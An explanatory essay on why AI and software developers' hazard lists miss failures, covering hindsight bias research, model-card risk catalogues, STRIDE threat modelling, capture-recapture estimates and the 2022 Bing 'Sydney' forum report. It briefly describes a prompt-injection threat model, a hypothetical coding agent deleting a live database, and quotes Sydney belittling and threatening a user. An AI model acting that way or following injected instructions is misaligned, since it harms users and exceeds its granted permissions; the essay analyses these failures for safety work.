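# Why developers' hazard lists miss failures that outsiders find obvious

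## What counts as a missed failure, and when was it obvious beforehand?

Before release, developers of software and AI systems usually list the ways a system could cause harm. They use the list to decide what to test, what to fix and whether to release the system. Some later failures are missing from the list, and after several well-known ones, people outside the company have said the danger was obvious. That complaint may be only hindsight about a failure that surprised everyone, but if it is right, the developer could have caught the failure easily by asking someone else.

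### Hazards, threat models and hazard lists

Safety engineers distinguish a hazard from a harm. A hazard is a state or behaviour of a system that can lead to harm; the harm is the injury or loss itself. Suppose a coding agent, an AI program that writes and runs code for its user, has permission to delete a company's database. The permission is a hazard, though it may exist for years without causing harm. If the agent deletes the database, the loss of customer records is the harm.

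A threat model is a statement of who or what could cause harm, by what route, and under which assumptions. One for the coding agent could be that a stranger hides instructions in a web page, and the agent, which holds the user's passwords, reads the page and follows the instructions. A hazard list is any written record, formal or informal, of what could go wrong with a system. An insider is anyone who helped design, build or approve the system, and everyone else is an outsider.

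AI developers' hazard lists take several forms. A model card is a short document that gives a model's intended uses, test results and known limitations, usually with a section on risks. A system card is longer and covers the model together with its safeguards. OpenAI published one with GPT-4 in March 2023. For that card, the company had let specialists in chemical, biological and nuclear risks use early versions of the model, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported in *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (2023). In a safety framework, the company commits in advance to watch a fixed set of dangers and to act when a model crosses a threshold in one of them. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked three: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity capabilities, and AI self-improvement. A fixed set makes it harder to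 drop a test quietly, but a danger outside the set gets attention only if some other document or team covers it.

Developers don't publish much of their hazard lists. In *7 takeaways from a year of building generative AI responsibly and at scale*, Microsoft described a central review in which its staff weigh data from testing, threat modelling and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). So a developer may have considered a hazard that its published system card omits. The internal record may come out later in court. According to *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal paper on AI and culpability, manufacturers' internal risk assessments routinely serve as evidence of which hazards "were known or knowable".

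### Four kinds of miss

A miss is a failure that occurred and that the hazard list did not name, had excluded, or had rated as negligible. Experiments since the 1970s have measured how much such lists leave out, but a count of omissions does not explain how each one came about. Take an invented case in which a coding agent deletes a customer's live database. The same deletion could have any of these histories:

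- Nobody thought of it. The team discussed bad code and leaked passwords, and deletion never came up.
- The team thought of it and ruled it out of scope, because the manual tells customers to run the agent on a copy.
- The team listed it and rated it too low, on the grounds that the agent asks before it deletes anything.
- Someone in the organisation knew, and the list never received it. A support engineer had watched the agent delete a database during a customer trial, and closed the ticket.

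A company that treats all of these as failures of imagination will spend its money on the wrong fixes. If nobody thought of deletion, the team needs new ideas, from different people, a procedure that forces unfamiliar questions, or more testing. If the team considered deletion and ruled it out, it helps to write down the assumption behind the exclusion (that customers work on a copy) and check after release whether it holds. If the team rated the hazard too low, it needs better estimates, from trials or the record of similar systems, and a colleague with enough standing to dispute the rating. If a support engineer knew about the problem, another workshop for the safety team will achieve little unless the engineer attends. The company also has to fix the process for getting problems from support tickets onto the hazard list.

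Of these, the failure that nobody thought of is the hardest to plan for, since the team cannot say what it is looking for. It can still estimate how much of it remains. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, adapt a method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 for a problem like this one: after a naturalist has recorded many animals, how likely is it that the next one belongs to a species not yet on the record? In their version a developer runs the system on tasks drawn from its expected use. After each session the developer notes whether the output contains a failure and whether that failure is new, which can mean that none of the fixes already in place would deal with it. After *t* sessions the quantity of interest is

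*R*ₜ = P(session *t* + 1 contains a failure unlike any seen so far, given the first *t* sessions).

The method yields an upper bound on *R*ₜ that holds, with high probability, at every step at once. The developer can therefore check the bound after each session and stop testing when it falls below a chosen tolerance ε. The chance that the true value is still at or above ε when testing stops is at most α, which the developer also chooses. If the bound held only at each step separately, a developer who checked repeatedly and stopped the first time it fell below ε would too often stop while the true value was still too high.

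*R*ₜ counts every new failure equally, so it can be small even when a rare catastrophe remains possible. The guarantee also depends on the test tasks resembling real use. Li and colleagues can correct for a difference only if they know what it is, so the bound does not cover uses the developer never expected.

### Hindsight bias

After a failure, these histories all look much the same to outsiders, who see that the danger was there and the developer did not act. Hindsight bias, people's tendency to judge an event as more foreseeable once they know its outcome, makes it even harder to tell which failures the developer could have foreseen.

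The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff ran the founding experiments on hindsight with students in Israel, and reported them in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003). He gave the students a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know, along with four possible outcomes. One passage described the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Others covered a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two patients in psychotherapy. One group was not told the result and assigned the four outcomes probabilities that added up to 100%. Four other groups read the same passage plus a sentence saying that one of the outcomes had happened. Each of these groups was given a different outcome, so three of the four read something false.

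Students who did not know the result gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8%, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2%. Students who believed the Gurkhas had won, which never happened, gave that outcome 38.4%, compared with 21.3% among those who did not know the result.

In Fischhoff's second experiment, 80 students read an outcome and had to answer as they would have without it. In his third, 94 students had to guess other students' answers. Most of the 94 had read an outcome, but they knew that the students whose answers they were guessing had not.

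| Task | Reported outcomes that got a higher probability | Mean rise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge the event, knowing the outcome | 24 of 24 | 10.8 points |
| Answer as if you did not know it | 13 of 16 | 9.2 points |
| Guess what others, who did not know it, answered | 14 of 16 | 8.7 points |

The lower two rows are more important than the top row, where the rise is not clearly a mistake. As Fischhoff points out, a person who learns an outcome may have good reason to revise an opinion. But in the other two tasks, the students were told to set the outcome aside, and they barely managed to. A commentator who says after an AI failure what the developer must have seen is doing one of those tasks, guessing what uninformed others thought.

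Knowing the outcome also changed which facts looked important. One sentence of the Gurkha passage stated that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who were not given an outcome rated its relevance at 4.28 on a seven-point scale, while those who believed the British had won rated it at 5.78. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who had studied the warnings before Pearl Harbor, as saying that a signal is "always crystal clear" after the event but has conflicting meanings before it.

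The effect was consistent but not huge. Reporting an outcome roughly doubled its judged odds on average, which would raise an analyst's estimate for a hazard from 10% to about 18%. Only 2.1% of the students who knew an outcome called it certain. If the laboratory is any guide, hindsight can make a modest risk look larger, but it isn't enough to make a remote possibility look like something "anyone" would have seen. Unlike a paragraph about 1814, real failures come with victims and someone to blame, so they may well produce a stronger effect.

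Attempts to repeat the experiments have had mixed results. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, lists three attempts. Chen and colleagues succeeded in 2021 with 890 participants and an effect of *d* = 0.60, meaning that the group averages differed by 0.6 of a standard deviation. The other two attempts failed. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the second experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, with an effect of only *d* = 0.12 when they pooled all comparisons. Pinto reported the other failure in 2024. Both studies extended the experiment to depressive symptoms and their wording is nearly the same, so they may well report one sample. According to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, Chen and colleagues also repeated a related 1977 experiment by Slovic and Fischhoff, with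 608 people, and found an effect of *d* = 0.40.

The bias looks steadier in studies that test memory directly. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, 399 people recalled how confident they had been before a task, and their memories had shifted towards how well they actually did (*d* = 0.36). The study's training did not reduce the shift. But people can misremember their expectations without feeling that the outcome was foreseeable. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants' recalled expectations moved towards the outcome, while their ratings of how foreseeable it had been went down.

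That last result is a reason to be wary of insiders too. Knowing the outcome can lead people to say "nobody could have seen it" as much as "anyone could have seen it", and the people responsible have reason to prefer the former. Both remarks are weak evidence after the event. The value of "anyone could have seen it" depends on how much more often people say it about foreseeable failures than about unforeseeable ones. If they say it after nearly every bad failure, it does little to distinguish the two. *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark for finding wording in news that biases readers, lists "anyone could have seen this coming" among the signs of hindsight bias. It also lists the selective citing of early warnings, which is harder to spot because the warnings are real. *Complexity in simulation-based education* notes that safety experts have long complained of the same problem in accident investigations.

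### A test of obviousness

A failure counts as obvious beforehand if someone named it in a specific, dated statement before it happened. Four questions help determine whether a failure meets this definition.

*Was there a dated warning?* If a warning appears in a reliably dated document, readers don't have to trust anyone's memory of it. Psychologists use a similar safeguard when they preregister a study by filing their predictions before they collect data. *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, by Rubin, relays an argument by Hartmut Blank and colleagues (2026) that preregistration's power to protect researchers from hindsight bias "has been taken for granted". Even if preregistration doesn't protect them, readers can still compare a dated warning with the later failure.

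A useful warning is specific enough that a team could try to reproduce the behaviour. It names the system and the behaviour, and ideally the conditions. "Chatbots can behave badly" is too vague because it fits almost any chatbot scandal.

If the warning came from an outsider, the danger was visible without inside knowledge. An insider's warning may show only that the organisation knew about the danger, which is a different fault from missing it and needs a different remedy.

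People seldom ask how many equally confident warnings came to nothing, and this is the hardest question to answer because nobody collects the warnings that proved wrong. Suppose a forum receives 200 posts a year alleging that some product is dangerous, and two of them warn of a failure that later happens. Those two posts look like foresight to someone who reads them afterwards, but a safety team reading all 200 beforehand has a source that is right one time in a hundred.

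However, a poor hit rate does not excuse ignoring the source. Suppose a warning is right with probability *p*, the failure would do harm *L*, and a check takes effort *c*, measured in the same units. The check is worthwhile whenever *pL* is greater than *c*, assuming that it would catch the failure and that the team could then prevent it. Even if the warning has only a one in a hundred chance of being right, an afternoon of testing is worthwhile when the failure would destroy a year's work. The questions apply to a stray complaint as much as to the published warnings that preceded the break-in by OpenAI's models at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

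### The Bing report of November 2022

Microsoft opened its new Bing, a search engine with a chatbot built on GPT-4, to a limited group of users on 7 February 2023. Within days, users published hostile and bizarre conversations with it. In the best-known conversation, the chatbot told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine and that it loved him.

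On 20 February Ben Schmidt, of the data company Nomic, drew attention to a thread on Microsoft's own support forum titled *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*. It was dated 23 November 2022, 76 days before the launch. Simon Willison (2023), in *20th February 2023*, pointed out that this was also a week before the release of ChatGPT. A user in India, posting as Deepa Gupta, complained that the bot "became rude" after it was compared with a robot. When Gupta threatened to report the bot, it answered "No one will listen to you or believe you" and then "You are irrelevant and doomed" (quoted in Mollman, 2023, *'You are irrelevant and doomed'*). Willison also quoted the bot as saying "I do not learn or change from your feedback."

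The date is well supported, because several journalists read the thread on Microsoft's site that month. Microsoft did not comment on the exchange when Fortune magazine asked. The forum has since gone offline, but an archived copy survives. The wording is a little less certain, because Mollman could not confirm that the replies were authentic. They do resemble the replies that Roose and others got in February, and unless someone altered the post later, its author could not have copied them from those transcripts.

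The thread was also specific. It named the bot and the behaviour and included the text. Marcus (2023), in *What did they know, and when did they know it*, found a further complaint in it, dated 5 December. The cause was less clear. Microsoft later blamed long sessions, and Windows Central, in *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India 4 months ago, and no one noticed*, interpreted the thread as an example of the same problem. A team with only the post would have had to work that out.

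Critics also cited as a warning Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft withdrew within a day in 2016 after it posted racist messages. Matsakis (2023), in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'*, found it "bewildering" that the company had missed "some of the more obvious flaws" after that experience. Tay was a good reason to test what happens when users provoke a bot, but it was no reason to expect that Sydney would turn on a user who complained.

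Gupta was an outsider, though one could reasonably object that Gupta was using a different system, because a Microsoft spokesperson said that the tests in India, which began in late 2020, used "earlier models". That objection is weaker now. According to the Indian newspaper Madhyamam, Microsoft at first denied testing GPT-4 on Bing in India, then confirmed it after an investigation by the New Yorker. The confirmation does not establish which model answered Gupta.

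The case is weakest on the number of false alarms. To judge how the thread looked in November, we would need to see the other complaints about the chatbot from that year and know what share came to nothing. The closest thing to a count came from Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Bing, who wrote that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". Matsakis reports that he later conceded his team had missed some cases. If such complaints were that rare, one should have stood out to anyone looking for it. But nobody outside Microsoft noticed the thread either until the scandal gave them a reason to search.

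By the definition above, then, the bot's hostility to users was obvious beforehand, but the claim that anyone could have foreseen it is much harder to support.

The kind of miss is less certain. Microsoft (2023) stated in April, after the launch, that it had worked to identify and measure potential harms before release. In an interview that Microsoft published, one of its researchers recalled that the team had seen the need to extend its methods to "dynamic conversations". So someone had thought of the general danger. Yet in its first report on the preview, *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*, the company called the use of the chatbot for social entertainment something "we didn't fully envision", and it wrote in a later post that long, intricate sessions were "not something we would typically find with internal testing". No amount of testing on expected tasks would close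 this gap.

There are also signs that Microsoft rated the risk low. The same first report assured users that the bad replies took a lot of prompting and that most people would not run into them. Days later Microsoft capped sessions at five turns, while noting in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages, which is still a great many conversations for a popular product. Warren's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about Bing's bizarre AI responses* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI, an insider here because it built the model, had urged Microsoft to go slowly.

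The forum thread fits best with the support engineer's closed ticket. Microsoft's trial outside the lab had already produced the behaviour, though Kevin Scott, the company's chief technology officer, may have been right when he said of the Roose conversation that such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab". The employee who answered Gupta's thread wrote that she was not sure she understood the post, and asked whether it was about Bing at all. She may never have heard the name Sydney, an internal code name that the thread's title misspelled. If she had passed the thread to someone who knew the name, that person could have spent an hour provoking the bot.

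## How much do hazard lists leave out?

Bing is a single, notorious case, so it is a poor guide to how complete hazard lists usually are. Completeness is hard to measure because it requires counting hazards that nobody wrote down, so researchers have mostly compared lists with either the harms that later reached the news or other people's lists for the same system.

### Model cards on Hugging Face

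The largest count comes from *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025), which collected all 461,181 model cards on Hugging Face in July 2024. About 300,000 other models had no card. A search found sections on risks, limitations, bias, misuse or similar subjects in 64,116 of the cards, or 14%.

Most of those sections had no real content about risk. In 52,983 cards, the developer had left in the site's template text, which asks for a description of the risks, and some other developers had only referred readers to another model's card. That left 9,668 cards with real content, about 2% of the total. Many of those developers had copied their text from someone else, and once Rao and colleagues removed the copies, 2,672 cards remained.

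They then used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to extract each risk from these cards as a short phrase starting with a verb, such as "Underperforms on non-English languages". On a test sample of 50 cards, its output matched human readers' 90% of the time. Software removed exact and near duplicates, leaving 3,588 risks. One of the researchers then merged entries with the same meaning by hand, and a second checked the decisions, leaving 2,863 distinct risks in the final catalogue.

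The entries vary widely in quality. "Makes mistakes" and "generates confusion" don't help anyone plan a test, but one developer noted that a model has "biases toward anime female characters", which a tester could check in a few minutes.

The share of cards with a risk section had been slightly higher two years earlier, at 17% in a snapshot from October 2022. The original sections were also longer, averaging 883 characters compared with 760 in 2024. Rao and colleagues suspect that the decline came from the growing number of models that developers adapt from an existing one, keeping its card. If so, an omission in a popular model's card can spread to every model adapted from it.

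The published hazard list is blank for about 98% of these cards. This shows a gap in documentation, but a developer who leaves the template unfilled may still have thought about the risks, or may have decided that a small experimental model wasn't worth the effort. The filled-in cards are better evidence of which risks developers think of.

### Developers' concerns and recorded harms

Rao and colleagues compared the cards with two other collections, sorting all three into the same seven categories. The MIT AI Risk Repository holds 967 risks taken from 43 frameworks, mostly written by researchers. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near-harms from AI systems, had 869 incidents in January 2025, based on 4,406 news reports.

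| Category | Developers' cards | Researchers' frameworks | Recorded incidents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 44.5% | 17.6% | 27.5% |
| System safety, failures and limitations | 37.3% | 23.3% | 23.9% |
| Misinformation | 10.2% | 5.8% | 12.9% |
| Malicious use | 4.0% | 16.6% | 22.4% |
| Privacy and security | 2.9% | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7.0% | 1.5% |
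| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 0.5% | 18.1% | 3.6% |

Developers wrote mostly about bias and about models that don't work properly, and those two categories cover about half of the recorded incidents. The big gap is in malicious use, which accounts for 4% of developers' mentions, 17% of researchers' risks and 22% of incidents. About two thirds of the difference between developers' mentions and incidents comes from one subcategory, "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation", which makes up 14.7% of incidents but only 2.4% of developers' mentions and 4.6% of researchers' risks. Many of the malicious uses researchers listed involved disinformation, cyberattacks or weapons instead.

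The table's columns are shares of attention, so they don't measure how many hazards developers missed. If a developer lists 25 hazards, and one is that fraudsters will use the model to imitate people's voices, malicious use makes up 4% of the list. If voice fraud then accounts for 22% of the incidents involving the model, the two figures match the table even though the developer foresaw the fraud, because a list needs to name a hazard only once, however often it happens.

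Conversely, a list can have an entry in the right category and still miss the failure. For one text-to-video model, the developer listed "outputs realistic faces". Rao and colleagues point out that this could lead to the deepfake scams in the incident database, but also to many other harms, and that the entry does little to help anyone prevent them. An entry that vague would not count as naming the failure under the test of obviousness set out earlier.

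No one matched the cards to the incidents, either. A scam in the database may have involved a commercial product whose maker never published a card on Hugging Face, and the developers who wrote the cards may never have had an incident. Anyone can upload a model to Hugging Face, and most of the cards come from individuals and small teams, so the cards are weak evidence about the hazard lists of OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, which have staff for this work and keep much of it private.

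The 4% in the developers' column partly reflects which model cards people copy, because the column counts all 37,401 mentions of risk, including copies. A paragraph that a thousand people pasted into their cards counts a thousand times. On average, each distinct risk in the catalogue accounts for about 13 mentions.

The incidents come from the news, and news outlets tend to cover a deepfake of a politician more readily than the slow loss of illustrators' income. This probably explains much of the gap in the bottom row of the table, where socioeconomic and environmental harms make up 18% of researchers' risks but under 4% of incidents. Rao and colleagues call the researchers' attention to such harms forward-looking. That may be right, but anyone who excuses the researchers' surplus should be equally careful in interpreting the developers' shortfall in fraud.

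I would still take the fraud figure seriously, because it is so large and because a second study points the same way.

In *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people who build software on models that others have trained, surveyed another 86, and compared their concerns with 874 incidents from the same database. They identified eight kinds of concern from the interviews, and two coders assigned each incident to one or more of them.

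Thirteen of the 16 interviewees mentioned harmful or biased output, which featured in 32% of incidents. Only five mentioned malicious use (28% of incidents) and six mentioned irresponsible or unintended use (31%). Half mentioned data leaks, which featured in only 2% of incidents. Newspapers are much less likely to report a leak inside a company than a chatbot's racist joke, so this last difference may reflect news coverage more than how often leaks happen.

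By contrast, when the survey listed the concerns for respondents, 87% rated malicious use as very or extremely important, and 81% said the same of irresponsible use. Average scores for all eight concerns fell between 4.21 and 4.56 out of 5. The respondents were different people from the interviewees, and ticking "very important" takes little effort. But the difference suggests that a developer can leave a hazard off a list and still immediately agree that it matters when someone else names it. The next section covers psychologists' experiments on why this happens.

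Sixteen people is a small sample, so any estimate from it is rough. If each developer has a 5 in 16 chance of thinking of malicious use unprompted, the chance that five developers working independently would all overlook it is (11/16)⁵, or about 15%. The figure is probably higher for a real team, because colleagues who share an office and a training course are not independent.

The study could not have found a hazard that none of its interviewees imagined, because the coders sorted the incidents under the interviewees' own concerns. The interviewers also steered interviewees back to immediate technical failures when they brought up carbon emissions or superintelligence. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the interviewees had not necessarily built any of the systems in the database.

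*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) examines 499 reports of harm involving generative AI, drawn from two public databases, and records what went wrong and who was harmed in each. Malicious use contributed to 198 incidents, about 40%, and many of these involved deepfakes. Most of the incidents harmed people who had not been using the system, such as the subject of a fake video. A developer who tests only what happens between the model and its user will miss those harms.

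The coders recorded "unanticipated use", meaning that the developer had failed to anticipate a plausible use of the system, in just six incidents. That count includes only cases where the failure to anticipate was visible from outside, so it doesn't measure how much hazard lists leave out. The coders worked from press reports, not hazard lists, and could rarely have known what a developer had anticipated.

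The way they built their list of harms is better evidence. They started with two existing taxonomies and added whatever the incidents required. They did some regrouping and borrowed from a third taxonomy, but they report only one harm that earlier literature had not captured. In 26 incidents, floods of AI-generated material overwhelmed the people who had to sort it, as when several magazines closed their submission portals. Earlier researchers' combined lists had therefore covered nearly every broad kind of harm in the incidents. This suggests that few failures fall outside every category anyone has thought of, although it isn't a clean test of foresight, because one of those taxonomies had been tried out on reported incidents. Sydney's hostility also belonged to a familiar category.

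### Seven teams and one ammonia store

A fairer way to compare lists is to give several teams the same system. The best-documented attempt is the ASSURANCE project, which ran from 1998 to 2001 in the chemical industry. European law requires risk analyses of dangerous sites, and regulators want to know whether two analysts would reach the same answer. In an earlier exercise, in 1988–1990, 11 teams produced very different results, but the exercise did not show why (Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou, *ASSURANCE*, 2000).

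Seven teams, including the British safety regulator, a Dutch research institute and an Italian university, analysed a real ammonia store. It had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes, ten pressurised tanks of up to 100 tonnes each, a ship terminal, a pipeline and a station for road tankers. The teams received the same documents, visited the plant once for two days, and shared the answers to their questions. Each team chose its own method of finding hazards. Some worked backwards from an accident to its possible causes, some asked how each part might fail, and others used checklists drawn from past accidents.

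*Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports that all seven teams found the most important hazards, but that the accident scenarios they selected "differ substantially in detail". A separate paper on the project, *EU Advances in identifying sources of uncertainty in risk analyses* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues), adds that each team had some scenarios that others lacked, partly because no two had used exactly the same method. The organisers had to agree on 11 reference scenarios before the teams could compare their calculations. The organisers never published the detailed comparison of the lists, so there is no percentage for the overlap.

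How reassuring this is depends on what the list is for. A planner deciding how far from the plant to allow houses needs to know the worst accidents, and any of the seven lists would have included them. An engineer trying to prevent accidents also needs to know the causes, and the teams agreed much less on those. The events they identified as possible triggers for the scenarios overlapped only partly. Lauridsen and colleagues warn in a footnote against extending the good result to accident prevention, because the methods differ greatly in how well they identify hazards and the measures that would prevent them.

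Teams probably thought of some of the missing scenarios but rated them too low to keep. Before selecting scenarios for detailed study, most teams discarded those with the mildest consequences, however frequent, and then those that were both fairly mild and very rare.

The teams also rated the same hazards very differently. For the rupture or disconnection of the arm that unloads road tankers, one team's estimate works out to once in about 270 years and another's to once in nearly seven million. Estimates of how far the gas from a burst pressurised tank could kill ranged from 570 to 3,800 metres. The six teams that calculated frequencies mostly agreed on which scenarios were the most and least likely, but with estimates this far apart, one team can dismiss as negligible a hazard that is on every team's list.

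The teams had less contact with the plant's staff than analysts normally have, and some of the differences came from misunderstandings about the plant's layout. But ammonia storage is a well-understood technology with decades of accidents to learn from, so there is little reason to expect seven teams analysing a new AI agent to agree more closely.

### Counting overlooked threats in software

Software security offers evidence closer to AI. Many companies use STRIDE, a Microsoft method named for six types of threat: spoofing (posing as another user or program), tampering, repudiation (denying that one did something), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege. The analyst diagrams how data moves through the system and marks which types apply to each part. For each combination of part and threat type, the analyst then goes through a checklist of concrete threats and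 writes down the relevant ones.

In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen had 57 final-year master's students in computer science use the technique to analyse a system for publishing digital newspapers, taken from a real project with European publishers. In the first two years of the study, 41 students in ten teams worked from about 50 pages of documentation. In the third year, 16 more analysed a version that already had controls on who could log in and what they could do. The researchers counted the valid threats the students found per hour, the incorrect threats they reported, and the threats they overlooked.

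The students had little difficulty learning the method, but it took them a lot of time. They overlooked many threats even though they had a checklist and the system was small enough to describe in 50 pages. Experienced engineers might do better, but they would usually have a larger system to analyze and a deadline.

To count the threats a team overlooked, researchers need a reference list of the threats that were there to find. A threat missing from the reference list as well is not counted, so the team's measured share of threats found tends to be too high. This may be one reason why studies often measure something easier. Mbaka and Tuma (2022), in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, compared the variants on productivity and precision. Precision is the share of listed threats that are correct, so a team that lists only one threat scores 100% if that threat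 is correct, however many others it missed.

The length of a list is also a poor guide to how much it leaves out. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), a case study from the car industry, one team documented 27 threats with STRIDE and another documented 13 with a variant meant to focus on fewer threats. But 15 of the first team's descriptions lacked enough information to judge, which left 12 correct threats against the second team's 13.

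### Estimating what nobody listed

When two teams have analysed the same system separately, researchers can use the overlap between their lists to estimate how many hazards both missed. Biologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and see what share of a second catch is marked.

Say team A lists 40 hazards and team B lists 30, with 15 in common. Team B found 15 of A's 40, or 37.5%. If B is no better or worse at finding A's hazards than any others, its 30 hazards are also about 37.5% of the total. The total is therefore

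*N* ≈ 40 × 30 / 15 = 80.

The two lists together contain 40 + 30 − 15 = 55 different hazards, which leaves about 25 that neither team found.

The formula's weak point is its assumption that B's chance of finding a hazard doesn't depend on whether A found it. In practice, some hazards are easy and both teams find them. Suppose a system has 100 hazards, 50 of them easy, which each team finds 80% of the time, and 50 hard, which each finds 20% of the time. Each team will list about 50 hazards, and about 34 will be on both lists (32 easy and 2 hard). The formula gives 50 × 50 / 34, or about 74 hazards in total. Since the two lists together cover 66, the teams would conclude that they had missed about 8, when they had missed 34.

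In general, if the teams find shares *p*_A and *p*_B of the hazards, the estimate comes out at roughly

*N* × *p*_A*p*_B / (*p*_A*p*_B + *c*),

where *c* is the covariance between the two teams' finds, a measure of how far they tend to find the same hazards. Whenever *c* is positive, the estimate is too low. In the example *p*_A and *p*_B are both 0.5 and *c* is 0.09.

Shared blind spots are the extreme case. Suppose the system in the first example had another 40 hazards that neither team could have found, because everyone on both teams had the same training and had never met the system's users. The teams' lists would not change and the formula would still give 80, though the true total would be 120. ASSURANCE suggests the problem is real, since all seven teams agreed on the major accidents and differed on the details.

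The estimate can also be too high. This happens when one team looks only at the software and the other only at the people using it, because their lists will share few hazards. Somebody also has to decide when two entries describe the same hazard, which is hard if one of them is as vague as "makes mistakes".

The method takes developers little effort. Two groups write their lists separately before they meet, and someone counts the matches. If the groups have similar backgrounds, the result is best treated as a minimum. An estimate of 25 missing hazards is a good reason to keep looking, but a low estimate such as two doesn't justify stopping, because more may be missing.

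A different estimate needs only a record of past failures. It goes back to the work by I. J. Good behind the testing method described earlier, and to Alan Turing, whose idea Good developed. If *n* incidents have occurred and *f*₁ types of incident have occurred exactly once, then

P(the next incident is of a new type) ≈ *f*₁ / *n*.

The chance that the next incident will be of a new type is about equal to the share of recorded incidents whose type appears only once. Suppose an incident picked at random from the record had been the latest. It would have been new at the time only if no other incident in the record shared its type. A developer with 200 incident reports, 14 of them one of a kind, should therefore expect about a 7% chance that the next will be of a new type.

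The answer depends heavily on how finely one sorts the incidents. Li and colleagues recorded up to two kinds of harm for each generative AI incident, for a total of 802 entries. Twelve kinds, including addiction, job loss and self-harm, appear only once, so the formula puts the chance that the next entry is a new kind of harm at 12/802, or 1.5%. When the same incidents are sorted by what went wrong, they fall into 14 types, the rarest of which occurred twice, so the formula gives an implausible estimate of zero. Treating every incident as unique would give 100%. A safety team can sort incidents by fix, as in the testing method.

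Like the bound from that method, the estimate fails when use changes. If a developer has just given a chatbot access to users' email, a long record of incidents from the old version will make the new version look more familiar than it is.

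## Why do people who know a system well overlook ways it can fail?

The developers Gao and colleagues interviewed seldom brought up malicious use, but most of those who saw it listed on a survey called it very important. Psychologists found a similar pattern in the 1970s when they asked people why a car might not start. The best experiments on the subject involve cars, telephones and ordinary software, and many participants were students, so applying the results to AI developers takes some extrapolation.

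### Pruning bias

Safety engineers draw fault trees to work out how a failure could happen. The failure goes at the top, its possible causes branch out below it, and each cause can branch into more detailed ones. An engineer who estimates how likely the causes are can calculate how likely the failure is. The calculation leaves out any cause that nobody put on the tree, so the engineer also has to judge how much the tree is missing.

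*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978, reprinted in 2012) tested how well people make that judgement. The researchers showed college students a tree for a car that won't start. It had six branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh category for all other problems. The students imagined 100 trips delayed by starting trouble and divided them among the seven categories. Other students got a tree with three of the six branches missing. Everyone was warned in the instructions that the named categories probably didn't cover every possibility.

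Students who saw a shortened tree should have attributed more failures to "all other problems", because that category now included everything under the missing branches. One shortened tree left out the starting, ignition and mischief branches. Students who saw the full tree had attributed 39.0% of failures to those branches and 7.8% to "all other problems", so students who saw the shortened tree should have attributed 46.8% to "all other problems". They attributed 14.0%. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports the figures for each group, including some professional garage mechanics.

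| Group | Missing branches | Given to "all other problems" | Required for consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 93 students | None | 7.8% | – |
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, other engine problems | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 13 mechanics | None | 6.0% | – |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The students gave most of the missing share to the causes still listed. In the first shortened tree, for instance, they raised the battery's share from 26.4% to 43.2%. Psychologists call this pruning bias, the tendency to give too little weight to "everything else" when a list leaves causes out. In a follow-up study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely to have any trouble starting. The second error is more dangerous for a developer deciding whether to release a system, because a short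 hazard list would make the whole system look safer.

The mechanics averaged about 15 years of experience, yet Slovic and colleagues describe them as "almost as insensitive as lay persons" to the missing branches. Their data suggest the mechanics did a little better than that. Of the 38.1 percentage points that belonged to the missing branches, the mechanics moved 15.5, or 41%, to "all other problems". Students with the same tree moved 6.2 of 39.0 points, or 16%. With so few mechanics, the difference may be chance, and even they left most of the missing causes unaccounted for. They were also answering a questionnaire, and might have done better with a broken car in front of them.

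In *An Availability Bias in Professional Judgment*, Dubé-Rioux and Russo (1988) found the same bias in hospitality managers, so it isn't limited to students or to judgments about cars.

### Why missing causes get so little weight

The usual explanation is availability. People judge how common something is partly by how easily they can think of examples, and the label "ignition system" makes examples easier to think of than "all other problems" does. The categories may also be ambiguous. If the tree has no ignition branch, someone who thinks of a worn spark plug may count it under "other engine problems." Or people may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important, which would often be reasonable.

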